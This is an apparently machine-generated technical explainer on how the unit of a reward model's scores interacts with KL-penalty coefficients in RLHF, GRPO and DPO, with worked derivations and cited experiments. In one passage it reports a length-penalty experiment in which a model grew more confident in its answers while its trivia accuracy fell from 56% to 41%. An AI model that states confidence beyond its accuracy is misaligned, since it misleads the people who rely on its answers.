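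Reward models that rank responses about equally well can still differ in scale. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained reward models on the same 99,926 comparisons with five different losses. With hard labels, accuracy on new prompts ranged only from 73.4% to 74.9%, but the average size of the score gap ranged from 1.22 to 1.57. Even three runs with the Bradley–Terry loss that differed only in their random seed had average gaps of 1.45, 1.57 and 1.46. Softer labels shrank the gaps to between 78% and 93% of their hard-label size, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point. A developer who swapped one of these models for another and kept β fixed would change the strength of the penalty relative to the reward, and comparing the models' accuracy would not reveal the change.

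The stretching can also affect some responses more than others. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, reports that the standard loss produces sharp score differences even among high-quality samples. Adding pairs that labelers had judged ties reduced the advantage of the top-ranked samples.

### Calibrating scores on held-out comparisons

A developer can put raw scores into log-odds units with one extra measurement. The steps are to set aside comparisons on prompts that the reward model has not seen, compute the gap d = r_chosen − r_rejected for each, and find the temperature T that minimizes the average of

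−log sigmoid(d/T).

Dividing all scores by T keeps their ranking and makes one unit of reward equal to one nat of these labelers' log-odds, as closely as a single number can. T is a conversion factor for this reward model, not the labelers' choice temperature τ.

Suppose a model agrees with 74% of held-out labels and all its gaps have size 2.1. It predicts that the better-scoring response will win 89% of the time, which is overconfident. Its average loss is 0.66, only slightly below the 0.69 of a coin toss. The best T is 2, which lowers the prediction to 74% and the loss to 0.57.

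Lin and colleagues fitted such a temperature for each of their models on 11,026 comparisons and tested it on 11,535 others. Before calibration, the average gap in models with the Bradley–Terry loss differed by up to 18% between hard and soft labels. After calibration, these models' losses were all between 0.513 and 0.515, so most of the difference in the gap came from the unit of the reward.

However, a change in training can do more than change the unit. Lin and colleagues also rescaled each hard-label model to match the average gap of its soft-label counterpart, then changed the length, tone or formatting of responses. With the Bradley–Terry loss, they could not distinguish the soft-label models' reactions to these edits from those of the rescaled models. But with a loss that adapts its margins to each pair, one kind of soft label reduced the reaction by a further 2% to 3% of the average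 gap, which no single temperature could reproduce.

A single T also cannot correct uneven stretching of the gaps, such as the effect of random labeling errors. A curve fitted to the gaps might predict the labels better, but the adjusted gaps generally wouldn't match the differences in any reward. For example, if response A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, a curve that keeps gaps of 1 but turns gaps of 2 into 1.5 puts A 2 above C when the two steps are added, but 1.5 above C when they are compared directly. Dividing every gap by the same constant avoids this problem. A developer can still use different constants for different kinds of prompt, such as when a raw gap of 4 means a 73% preference on coding prompts but a 62% preference on poetry.

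The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts predictions into bins, compares the average predicted probability in each bin with the observed frequency, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes every pairwise comparison in both directions, so that the result does not depend on which response comes first. On such a set, a model that gives every response the same score has a calibration error of zero, because it always predicts 50% and the observed frequency is also 50%. The log loss is therefore a better guide for fitting T.

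*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports calibration errors of 26.7% for a baseline language model (70% accuracy), 10.6% for a trained reward model (81%) and 5.2% for a version with further tuning (91%). These errors are for sorting responses into bad, normal and good, so they cannot be converted into a temperature for the reward gap between two responses.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best of four responses. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, where a small error can ruin a whole answer. The formula in their appendix divides each response's score by the sum of the four scores, without exponentiating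 them. Presumably the scores are already exponentiated. Otherwise, rescaling the scores would leave the predictions unchanged and adding a constant would change them, the reverse of what happens in the Bradley–Terry model.

### What developers have done

Most developers have measured reward in standard deviations instead of log-odds. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, over prompts from their data and responses from the reference policy, to keep its scale consistent across training. In some experiments, they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time with a new random final layer. Without normalization, each retraining could have changed the unit mid-run. Their β is therefore in standard deviations of reward per nat of KL divergence, whether they held it constant or adjusted it automatically to move the divergence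 toward a target.

Meta's developers did something similar for the chat model Llama 2 in 2023. They had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, with scores between 0 and 1. For each response they used the safety score if the prompt was risky or that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. They then undid the sigmoid, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 2.2, and whitened the result by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They said they did this for stability and to balance the reward properly with the KL penalty. They set β to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, so each nat of KL divergence reduced the reward by 0.01 or 0.005 standard deviations. With unwhitened scores, the same values of β could make the penalty much stronger or weaker relative to the reward.

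According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, normalize the reward this way, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation before they subtract the KL penalty. The paper takes both numbers from a separate calibration dataset. A single mean and standard deviation did not work for scoring segments of a response instead of whole responses, because early segments typically get low scores and would all have received strongly negative rewards.

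Dividing the reward before subtracting the KL penalty changes the reward's scale relative to β. *REINFORCE++* (2025) subtracts the penalty first, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the batch, which is the set of responses in one training step. This rescales the reward and the penalty together, so β stays in the reward's original unit.

The unit also matters when a developer adds several rewards together. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, trained a medical question-answering model on a mixture of rule checks worth 0 or 1 and reward-model scores with a much wider range. In a plain sum, the reward-model scores would outweigh the rule checks. Before training, they had the starting policy answer a set of validation prompts and measured the mean and standard deviation of each reward on those answers. They used these fixed values to normalize the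 rewards throughout training, a method they call Reference-Frozen Normalization. They also capped normalized rewards at a limit such as 5 standard deviations in either direction, so improving a response beyond the upper limit adds no reward.

Comparing reward models also requires normalization. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow if a reward model barely separates the responses that the policy is likely to write. As the variance of the reward shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to that variance to the power −1/3. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the variance by c², so dividing all scores by 10 would raise this lower bound almost fivefold at a fixed KL coefficient. They therefore normalize reward models before comparing them, so that variance reflects separation instead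 of scale. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation within each prompt would erase the differences in separation, because every model would then have a variance of 1 on every prompt.

### Three spreads to divide by

"One standard deviation" is ambiguous until the developer specifies which scores it covers. The variance over all prompts is the average variance within a prompt plus the variance of the prompts' average scores. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 raw points within every prompt and 4 across the prompts' averages, perhaps because some prompts are harder. The standard deviation over all prompts is then √(3² + 4²) = 5. The last two rows of the table assume that, later in training, the policy's responses to each prompt have become more alike and the standard deviation within a prompt has fallen to 1.

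| Scores used | Spread in raw points | β = 0.1 in raw points per nat |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, all prompts together | 5 | 0.5 |
| Reference policy, one prompt | 3 | 0.3 |
| Current batch with many prompts, later in training | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| Current batch with one prompt, later in training | 1 | 0.1 |

Ziegler and colleagues used the spread over all prompts. This includes differences between prompts, which do not affect the optimum. In this example, these differences make the penalty two thirds heavier than it would be if the unit were the spread within a prompt. If the developer added easier and harder prompts to the data, the unit would grow without changing the choice between any two responses to the same prompt.

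Dividing by the spread within a prompt avoids this, but the developer still has to decide whether to use one average spread or a separate one for each prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a prompt whose responses earn 0, 0.5 and 1 with another whose responses earn 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing each set by its own standard deviation, 0.41 for the first and 0.041 for the second, turns both into −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the tenfold difference in spread disappears. Measured in the original unit, the same β is therefore ten times smaller on the second prompt. The popular algorithm GRPO divides by each prompt's own spread at every step. In a diagnostic experiment in the paper, training improved faster and reached a higher peak reward without this division. The paper considers the division often reasonable for rewards that only mark success or failure.

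### Frozen and running statistics

Batch statistics change as the policy learns. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) normalizes each reward by the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, and sets all the rewards to zero if they are identical. Xu and colleagues object to such online normalization because the rewards change quickly early in training, which makes the objective unstable. The changing statistics can also undo the KL penalty if the program normalizes the reward before subtracting the penalty.

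Suppose an automatic check gives 1 or 0, the reference policy answers every prompt correctly half the time, and β is 0.5 for normalized rewards. The standard deviation starts at 0.5, so the normalized gap between right and wrong answers is 2, and the optimal policy is right 98% of the time. With frozen statistics, that policy remains the optimum throughout training. With batch statistics, the standard deviation falls to 0.13 when the policy reaches 98%, which widens the gap to 7.5. The new optimal policy is wrong about 3 times in 10 million, and the next update of the unit weakens the penalty again. In this example, the penalty can stop the policy short of certainty only if β is at least about 1.5. With a β of 2, the policy settles at 76% correct, compared with 73% under frozen statistics.

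On hard prompts, the drift starts in the other direction. If the policy improves from 2% correct to 50%, the standard deviation rises from 0.14 to 0.5 and the normalized gap shrinks from 7.1 to 2, which makes the penalty relatively heavier. The drift reverses once the policy passes 50%.

The unit changes more slowly if the standard deviation covers more of the training history. *DCPO* (2025) defines a mean and standard deviation that accumulate over all training iterations so far. After nine iterations at 50% correct and one at 98%, the accumulated standard deviation is still 0.50, while the latest batch alone would give about 0.13. The unit still changes eventually, and it then depends on how training has gone.

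Freezing the statistics at the starting policy prevents all of this drift. For roughly normal scores, 1,000 independent samples are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 2%. But later rewards no longer have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which some developers want for stable updates. They can still get this by normalizing again after subtracting the penalty, as in *REINFORCE++*, because that step doesn't change the ratio of reward to β.

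## Setting the KL coefficient and carrying it over to another reward

Once the reward has a unit, a developer can choose β. For a given reward, the scale and β affect the optimum only through their ratio, so the developer tunes one number instead of two. A convenient form of the ratio is s/β, where s is the reward spread under the reference policy and β is the KL coefficient.

### One sweep instead of a grid

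Suppose a developer multiplies the same scores by 1, 5 and 25, which gives spreads of 2, 10 and 50 points, and tries four values of β with each. The table shows s/β for every run.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| s = 10 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| s = 50 | 250 | 50 | 10 | 2 |

The twelve runs have only six different optima, because the ratio is constant along each diagonal. If the three runs with a ratio of 2 end differently, the cause must be the learning process or chance, such as the random seed. Varying β at one reward scale is enough to explore the possible optima.

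### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the reference policy's responses to a prompt have normally distributed scores with mean m and standard deviation s. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and renormalizes, so the density of its scores is proportional to

exp(−(r − m)²/(2s²)) · exp(r/β).

Completing the square turns this into a constant times

exp(−(r − m − s²/β)²/(2s²)).

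The scores are still normal with standard deviation s, but their mean has risen by s²/β points, which is s/β standard deviations. To find the cost, average the log-ratio log(π_opt/π_ref) = r/β − log Z over the optimal policy. For a normal distribution log Z = m/β + s²/(2β²), so

KL = (m + s²/β)/β − m/β − s²/(2β²) = (s/β)²/2 nats.

With s = 2 and β = 1, the mean reward rises by 4 points, or two standard deviations, and the KL divergence is 2 nats. The penalty is 2 points, half of the gain. If the developer multiplies every score by five and leaves β at 1, the ratio s/β becomes 10 and the KL divergence rises to 50 nats. Raising β to 5 brings it back to 2 nats. Ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 are a reasonable first sweep because they give KL divergences of 0.125, 0.5, 2 and 8 nats.

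The spread of the reward usually differs between prompts, and the KL divergence grows with the square of the spread. If half the prompts have a spread of 1 and half a spread of 3, β = 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats on the first half and 4.5 nats on the second. The average is 2.5 nats, although a prompt with the average spread of 2 would have a KL divergence of only 2 nats. Predicting the average KL divergence therefore requires averaging the squared spreads.

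Normal rewards allow the largest gain at a given KL among sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that the average of a sub-Gaussian reward can rise by at most √(2σ²·KL), whatever the training algorithm. At 2 nats and σ = 2, this ceiling is 4 points, the same as the gain in the example. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) subtracts the penalty from the ceiling and finds that the difference is largest at σ²/(2β²) nats, the same KL as in the normal case.

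### Rewards of 0 and 1

If an automatic check gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). For a starting success rate p, the new rate q satisfies

q/(1 − q) = exp(1/β) · p/(1 − p),

and the cost is

KL = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time, so its odds of success are 0.25. With β = 1, the optimal policy has odds of 0.68, a success rate of about 40%, and a KL divergence from the reference of 0.11 nats. With β = 0.04, the odds rise by a factor of 72 billion, so the policy is almost always right, and the KL divergence is 1.6 nats. The optimal policy keeps the relative probabilities of the correct responses, so each can become at most five times as likely as under the reference policy. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed ln 5, however small β is.

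Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives these formulas and argues that developers should choose a target success rate instead of β, because β says little by itself about the resulting policy. The coefficient for a target q is 1 divided by the difference between the log-odds of q and those of p. For a target of 90%:

| Starting success rate | β for 90% success | Cost (nats) | Upper limit on cost (nats) |
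|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 20% | 0.279 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 90% | infinite | 0 | 0.11 |

Two runs with the same β and the same 0/1 reward can thus have quite different target success rates if they start from different models. The same is true of different prompts within a run. A β of 0.279 raises the success rate from 20% to 90% on one prompt, but from 1% to only 27% on a harder prompt and from 50% to 97% on an easier one. To set β from a target, a developer has to estimate the starting rate, which they can do by running the check on a batch of responses from the reference policy.

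### Where the normal formula fails

With a 20% starting success rate, the 0/1 reward has a standard deviation s of 0.4. At β = 0.04, the ratio s/β is 10, the same as in the example with normally distributed rewards, but the KL divergence is 1.6 nats instead of 50. The formula for normal rewards also predicts an average reward of 4.2, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The formula is more accurate at β = 1, where s/β is only 0.4. It predicts a success rate of 36% and a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, compared with the correct values of 40% and 0.11 nats.

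The best available response can also limit the gain on a learned reward. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give five responses, with scores of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 and so a standard deviation of 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the best response 83% of the time. The average score rises by 2.6 points, out of a possible 3, with a KL divergence of 1.0 nat. The formula for normally distributed rewards gives 4 points and 2 nats.

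Heavy upper tails cause the opposite error. If the scores have an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the normal formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.4 nats at β = 1.1, but the true value is 7.6. At β = 1 or below, exp(r/β) grows at least as fast as the tail shrinks, so Z is infinite and there is no optimum. A real reward model has a highest score, which guarantees an optimum, but a few extreme scores can still dominate it.

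A histogram of scores that looks normal is evidence only about the range the samples cover. At a ratio of 10, the optimal policy's average response would score ten standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. The reference policy would write a response that good about once in 10²³ attempts, so nobody can check the shape of the distribution there.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, for every distribution of scores, the optimal policy's gain in average reward over the reference policy is β[KL(π_opt‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_opt)]. This follows from averaging the log-ratio r/β − log Z under each policy and subtracting. In the 0/1 example with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.109 and 0.095 nats, and their sum matches the rise in the success rate from 20% to 40.5%.

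### A coefficient of zero

At β = 0, rescaling the reward no longer changes which policies are best, because the ratio s/β is infinite in every unit. If one response has the highest score, the best policy always gives that response, whatever the sizes of the reward gaps. The scale can still affect the size of the training steps.

With a 0/1 reward, many responses usually tie for the highest score, so the optimum is not unique when β is zero. Dymetman points out that a policy that repeats one memorized correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the full variety of correct answers. A small positive β makes the optimum unique, and as β approaches zero, that optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct responses.

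A real network may be unable to represent that limit. Dymetman gives an example with three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine sequences are correct, but the trained model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one. At β = 0.2 the model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. Other settings of the same model came much closer to the ideal spread over all nine, but they were correct less often, and correctness outweighs everything else when β is small.

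### Carrying β over to a new reward

Suppose a developer retrains a reward model and all its score gaps shrink by a fifth, so the spread falls from 2.0 to 1.6. With β still at 1 and normally distributed scores, the cost falls from 2 to 1.28 nats, although the new reward favors exactly the same responses as the old one. The remedy is to multiply β by the ratio of the spreads:

β_new = β_old · s_new/s_old = 1 · 1.6/2.0 = 0.8.

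Edits that remove a bias are harder to handle, because they change both what the reward favors and how large it is. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study edits that subtract a multiple of a feature, such as length, from the reward. Let α be the size of the old reward divided by the size of the edited one. They show that training on the edited reward with coefficient β has the same optimum as scaling that reward back to its old size and training with αβ. If the size falls from 2.0 to 1.6, then α is 1.25, and the effective β rises by a quarter. A before-and-after comparison at a fixed β therefore mixes the effect of removing the bias with that of changing the scale. They recommend reporting the size of the reward before and after the edit.

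They measure size by the root mean square of the scores on a set of evaluation data. Adding a constant to every score changes the root mean square but not the optimum, so the spread s within each prompt is the better measure for converting β.

Whether to convert β depends on why the spread fell. Suppose the old score was the sum of a quality part with a spread of 1.6 and an unrelated length bonus with a spread of 1.2, both normal. The total spread was √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2.0. Removing the bonus leaves 1.6, and the KL divergence at β = 1 again falls from 2 to 1.28 nats. But the quality part still rises by 1.6²/1 = 2.56 points, as it did with the bonus, because the other 0.72 nats came from making responses longer. Lowering β to 0.8 would bring the divergence back to 2 nats and raise the gain in quality to 3.2 points.

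So a developer who wants the same pressure on quality should lower β if the unit changed, but not if the edit removed only the length bonus, even though the spread fell from 2.0 to 1.6 in both cases. To tell which happened, the developer can compare the scores of responses of equal length. The gaps between those scores also shrink by a fifth if the unit changed, and stay the same if only the length bonus was removed.

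Removing a bias can even increase the reward's spread. Suppose the quality part has a spread of 2, the length bonus has a spread of 1.5, and their correlation is −0.5. The two partly cancel, so the total spread is 1.8, and removing the bonus raises it to 2. Lamparth and colleagues derive the general condition for such an increase, which requires the removed part to be sufficiently negatively correlated with the rest of the reward.

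Multiplying β by a single factor reproduces the old optimum only if the new reward is proportional to the old one, apart from a constant for each prompt. Otherwise, the developer has to choose what to hold fixed, commonly the KL divergence that the old run reached, since it measures how far the policy moved regardless of the reward. The developer can then try several values of β with the new reward and keep the one that ends at the same divergence.

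Samples from the reference policy give a starting value without any training. Score N responses to a prompt with the new reward, and give response i the weight w_i = exp(r_i/β)/Σ exp(r_j/β). The estimated cost of the optimum is then

KL ≈ Σ w_i · log(N·w_i).

The developer can compute this estimate of the KL divergence for many values of β, average it over prompts, and pick the β that gives the desired divergence. With N samples the estimate can't exceed log N, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples, and it becomes unreliable well below that limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* also uses reference samples and their scores, but to characterize the gain in reward.

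Two policies can have the same divergence and still behave differently, because they can move equally far in different directions. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 reward points per 100 tokens. At the highest penalty, responses were shorter, as intended, averaging 170 tokens instead of 204. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. They attribute the damage to the length penalty, because training without it left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The penalty changes the spread of the reward as well as its direction, so by their own argument, these figures alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

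### Setting a target for the KL divergence

Instead of choosing β, a developer can choose the KL divergence and let the program find β. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Their program first computes the relative error

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

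and then updates the coefficient:

β_new = β_old · (1 + 0.1·e).

β rises if the policy has moved too far and falls if it has not moved far enough. In one experiment the target was 8 nats. At 8.8 nats the error is 0.1, so β rises by 1%. At 12 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update.

With a KL target of K nats, the policy with the highest average reward within K nats of the reference is the same whether rewards are in points or hundredths of a point, because the constraint doesn't involve the reward. Only the β that enforces the constraint changes. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then β = s/√(2K), so a target of 2 nats gives β = 1 when s = 2 and β = 5 when s = 10.

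The starting value of β is still in units of reward. If a developer multiplies the rewards by five but not the initial β, the controller needs at least 81 updates to make up the difference, and the policy may drift too far in the meantime. If the developer rescales both, the controller behaves exactly as before, because it changes β by a percentage at each update.

A KL target also has drawbacks that a fixed β does not. If a reward model barely separates the responses, a fixed β leaves the policy near the reference, but a controller keeps lowering β until the policy reaches the target KL, even if the remaining differences in score are mostly noise. The target may also be unattainable by any optimal policy. For example, with a 0/1 reward and a 20% starting success rate, no β gives an optimal policy with a KL of 2 nats, so a controller with that target would keep lowering β toward zero. The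 policy could then reach 2 nats only by changing the relative probabilities of correct answers, which gains no reward.

The right target also depends on response length. The style tasks in Ziegler et al. used 24-token continuations, so 8 nats allowed an average of a third of a nat per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the same total would allow an average of 0.008 nats per token.

### Entropy targets for robots

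Soft actor-critic, a control algorithm that rewards a policy for its entropy, has a similar device, and its temperature α plays the role of β. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues explain that a good temperature is hard to set by hand because the size of the reward differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. They instead set a minimum for the policy's average entropy and let the entropy vary between situations, so that the policy can explore where the best action is unclear and act consistently where it is obvious.

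The temperature is then the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint. At each step the program updates it by

α_new = α_old − λ · (entropy − target),

where λ is a learning rate. If the policy is too random, α falls and the reward counts for more. If it is too predictable, α rises. In simulated control tasks, this worked well in every environment without separate tuning of the temperature.

As with a KL target, the unit of the reward does not affect the policy that solves the constrained problem. But this update adds to α, while Ziegler and colleagues' controller multiplies β. If all rewards are a thousand times larger, α has to change by a thousand times as much, in steps of the same size. Updating log α instead would avoid the problem.

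For continuous actions, the entropy target depends on the unit of the actions. Entropy is the average of −log of the density, and the density is probability per unit of the action. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, so a target of −1 nat corresponds to a width of 0.37. For a joint angle, that width is 21 degrees if the program uses radians, but 0.37 degrees if it uses degrees.

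Changing an angle's unit from radians to degrees adds log(180/π), about 4.05 nats, to the entropy. One of the robots in the paper has four legs, and each action sets a swing angle and an extension for every leg. Expressing the four angles in degrees would raise the entropy by 16.2 nats without changing how the robot moves, so the entropy target would have to rise by the same amount. A KL target does not have this problem because the change of unit multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. Language models do not have it either, because their actions are discrete tokens, which have probabilities rather than densities.

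### Coefficients in recent recipes

Developers now rarely use a controller. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, most have returned to a small constant β or dropped the penalty. The popular training library TRL has deleted its adaptive controller, and another library, open-instruct, uses a constant β of 0.05. Lambert gives no reward unit for this number, although its effect depends heavily on the unit. With a 0/1 reward, a β of 0.05 multiplies the odds of success by 485 million at the optimum, so it hardly limits the success rate. With a reward whose spread is 0.05, the same β would keep the KL divergence from the reference model to only half a nat at the optimum.

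Lamparth and colleagues used a β of 0.02 in their length-penalty experiment, where rewards were in points on the scale of Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model. They trained with GRPO, which usually divides rewards by their standard deviation across the responses to each prompt. If their implementation did this, the 0.02 is in standard deviations per nat, not points per nat.

Several recent recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert's examples include the language model GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3, and TMax, a recipe Lambert helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. In tests for TMax, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to 0. Lambert also shows a healthy training run with β = 0 on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, using a reward from automatic checks. Lambert thinks that such rewards are much less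 prone to over-optimization than learned reward models, and that in long tasks with many tool calls, drift between the model being trained and the copy that generates its training data is the more urgent problem.

A small KL coefficient on a learned reward may restrain a policy less than one might expect. Llama 2 (2023) used a β of 0.01, measured in standard deviations of reward per nat. If the reward's spread within a prompt, s, was near 1 in those units, then s/β was about 100, and the formula for normally distributed rewards puts the optimal policy 5,000 nats from the reference policy. Ordinary training cannot move a policy nearly that far. If the reference policy assigns an average log-probability of −1 to each token of a 300-token response, a policy that always writes that response is only 300 nats away. With such a small β, the learning rate and the length of training probably limit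 the policy more than the penalty does.

At the other extreme, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) tried KL coefficients of 0, 5, 50 and 500 in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*. They trained GPT-2 models so that the predictability of each word would better predict how long people look at it. The reward was minus the mean squared error of the predicted reading times in milliseconds, and they explain that they needed large coefficients because this reward is large. An error of 63 milliseconds gives a reward of about −4,000. A coefficient of 500 subtracts 500 square milliseconds from the reward for each nat of KL divergence. If they had measured time in seconds, the equivalent coefficient would have been 0.0005.

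Higher coefficients reduced both the divergence and the improvement in predicting reading times, but even with a coefficient of 500 the models consistently improved on the originals. The KL divergence used here runs from the reference to the trained model, the reverse of the usual direction, so the exp(r/β) formula does not describe the optimum. The scaling rule still applies because it holds for any penalty that does not contain the reward.

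To interpret a reported coefficient, readers also need to know the reference policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) measures the divergence from whichever recent version of the model generated the training data, so β penalizes moving away from that version instead of the original model. Over many updates, the policy can move far from the original model even if each update is small. Similarly, if a run resets its reference policy, the reported β means little without the number of resets.

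## Choosing the coefficient in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its single coefficient, b, reflects both the strength of the KL penalty and how noisy the labelers are, though many developers treat it as only the strength of the penalty.

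### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the optimum of KL-penalized training, in which π_opt(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

Suppose a labeler preferred response A to response B. The term with Z is the same for both responses, so the reward gap is βΔ, where

Δ = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

The margin Δ, in nats, is how far training has shifted the policy's log-odds toward A. A Bradley–Terry chooser with temperature τ picks A with probability sigmoid(βΔ/τ), so the loss for the pair is

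−log sigmoid(bΔ), with b = β/τ.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, gives this derivation with the noise scale τ written out and notes that the comparisons determine only the ratio. Most other papers set τ to 1 and write b as β. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, instead use τ for b and call it a temperature.

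Suppose a developer tries several values of b and gets the best policy at 0.05 instead of the usual 0.1. The labelers may be twice as noisy as the developer assumed, or the task may need half the KL penalty. The developer cannot tell which from these results, because both explanations give the same loss for every policy.

### What b measures

The reward unit cancels in the ratio β/τ, so b is the price of a nat of KL divergence in nats of preference log-odds. If a share p of labelers prefers A, the loss is lowest at

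Δ = log(p/(1 − p))/b.

With b = 1 and a reference policy that favors neither response, the policy would choose A as often as the labelers do. With b = 0.1, a 73% preference requires a 10-nat shift in the log-odds, which turns even odds into 22,000 to 1.

In principle, a DPO run with b = 0.1 has the same optimum as a reinforcement learning run with β = 0.1 on a reward model calibrated in log-odds. If 4 raw points of reward equal one nat of log-odds, the matching β for the raw reward is 0.4 points per nat of KL divergence.

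DPO users don't have to choose a reward unit, but the right coefficient b still depends on how noisy the labelers are. If the labelers were twice as noisy, keeping b at 0.1 would halve the policy's shifts from the reference model, and lowering it to 0.05 would restore them.

### The coefficient also changes the step size

The formula for the best margin describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Kruzhilov shows that b also affects how fast it gets there. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size

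b·sigmoid(−bΔ).

At the start Δ is zero, so the slope is b/2. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so halving b halves the first step.

Kruzhilov tested this on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference comparisons, with the model Qwen3-4B. The runs used SGD with a fixed learning rate of 0.0002 and differed only in b and the random seed. The size of the first gradient divided by b stayed constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of b.

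The policy's divergence from the reference peaked at an intermediate value of b. In a first sweep of four values, it was 0.54 nats per token at b = 0.01, 0.83 at b = 0.002 and 0.04 at b = 0.0005. If b were simply a KL penalty, the divergence would keep rising as b fell. The table also includes values from a denser sweep, and its last column comes from a formula explained below.

| b | KL (nats per token) | Average margin (nats) | Margin from formula |
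|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | none |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | none |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 424 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 461 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 275 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model in which training on a pair effectively stops once the slope falls below a threshold g. This threshold stands for the combined effect of gradient noise, the falling learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting b·sigmoid(−bΔ) equal to g gives the margin at which training stops:

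Δ = log(b/g − 1)/b, for b greater than 2g.

If b is 2g or less, the slope is below the threshold from the start and the policy doesn't move. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above the dead zone, the margin rises to a peak at b ≈ 4.6g and then falls. The observed peak, between 0.0025 and 0.003, implies that g is about 0.0006 and that the dead zone ends at about 0.0012.

The formula gets only the rough shape right. The observed average margins are about 30% of the predicted ones over most of the range, and Kruzhilov fits the height of the curve separately. Training also has some effect in the dead zone, since the run at b = 0.001 moved farther from the reference than the run at 0.04. The threshold g comes from the same sweep that the formula is meant to explain, and it would change with the learning rate.

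### Separating the two effects

Dividing the loss by b removes the extra factor from the slope. Kruzhilov also subtracts a constant so that the loss starts at zero, which gives the centered-softplus loss:

(1/b)·log((1 + exp(−bΔ))/2).

For any positive b, the same policy minimizes this loss and the standard one. The slope of this loss has size sigmoid(−bΔ), which starts at 1/2 for every b. If training stops when that size falls to g, the final margin is log(1/g − 1)/b, so a smaller b always gives a larger margin. As b approaches zero, the loss becomes −Δ/2, whose slope is constant, and runs with b = 0 were less stable.

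The new loss is no better as an objective than the standard loss, and Kruzhilov does not claim that it is. Under SGD, the two losses give the same updates if the new loss's learning rate is b times the standard one. In eight pairs of runs matched this way, Kruzhilov found no statistically significant difference on two tests of instruction following.

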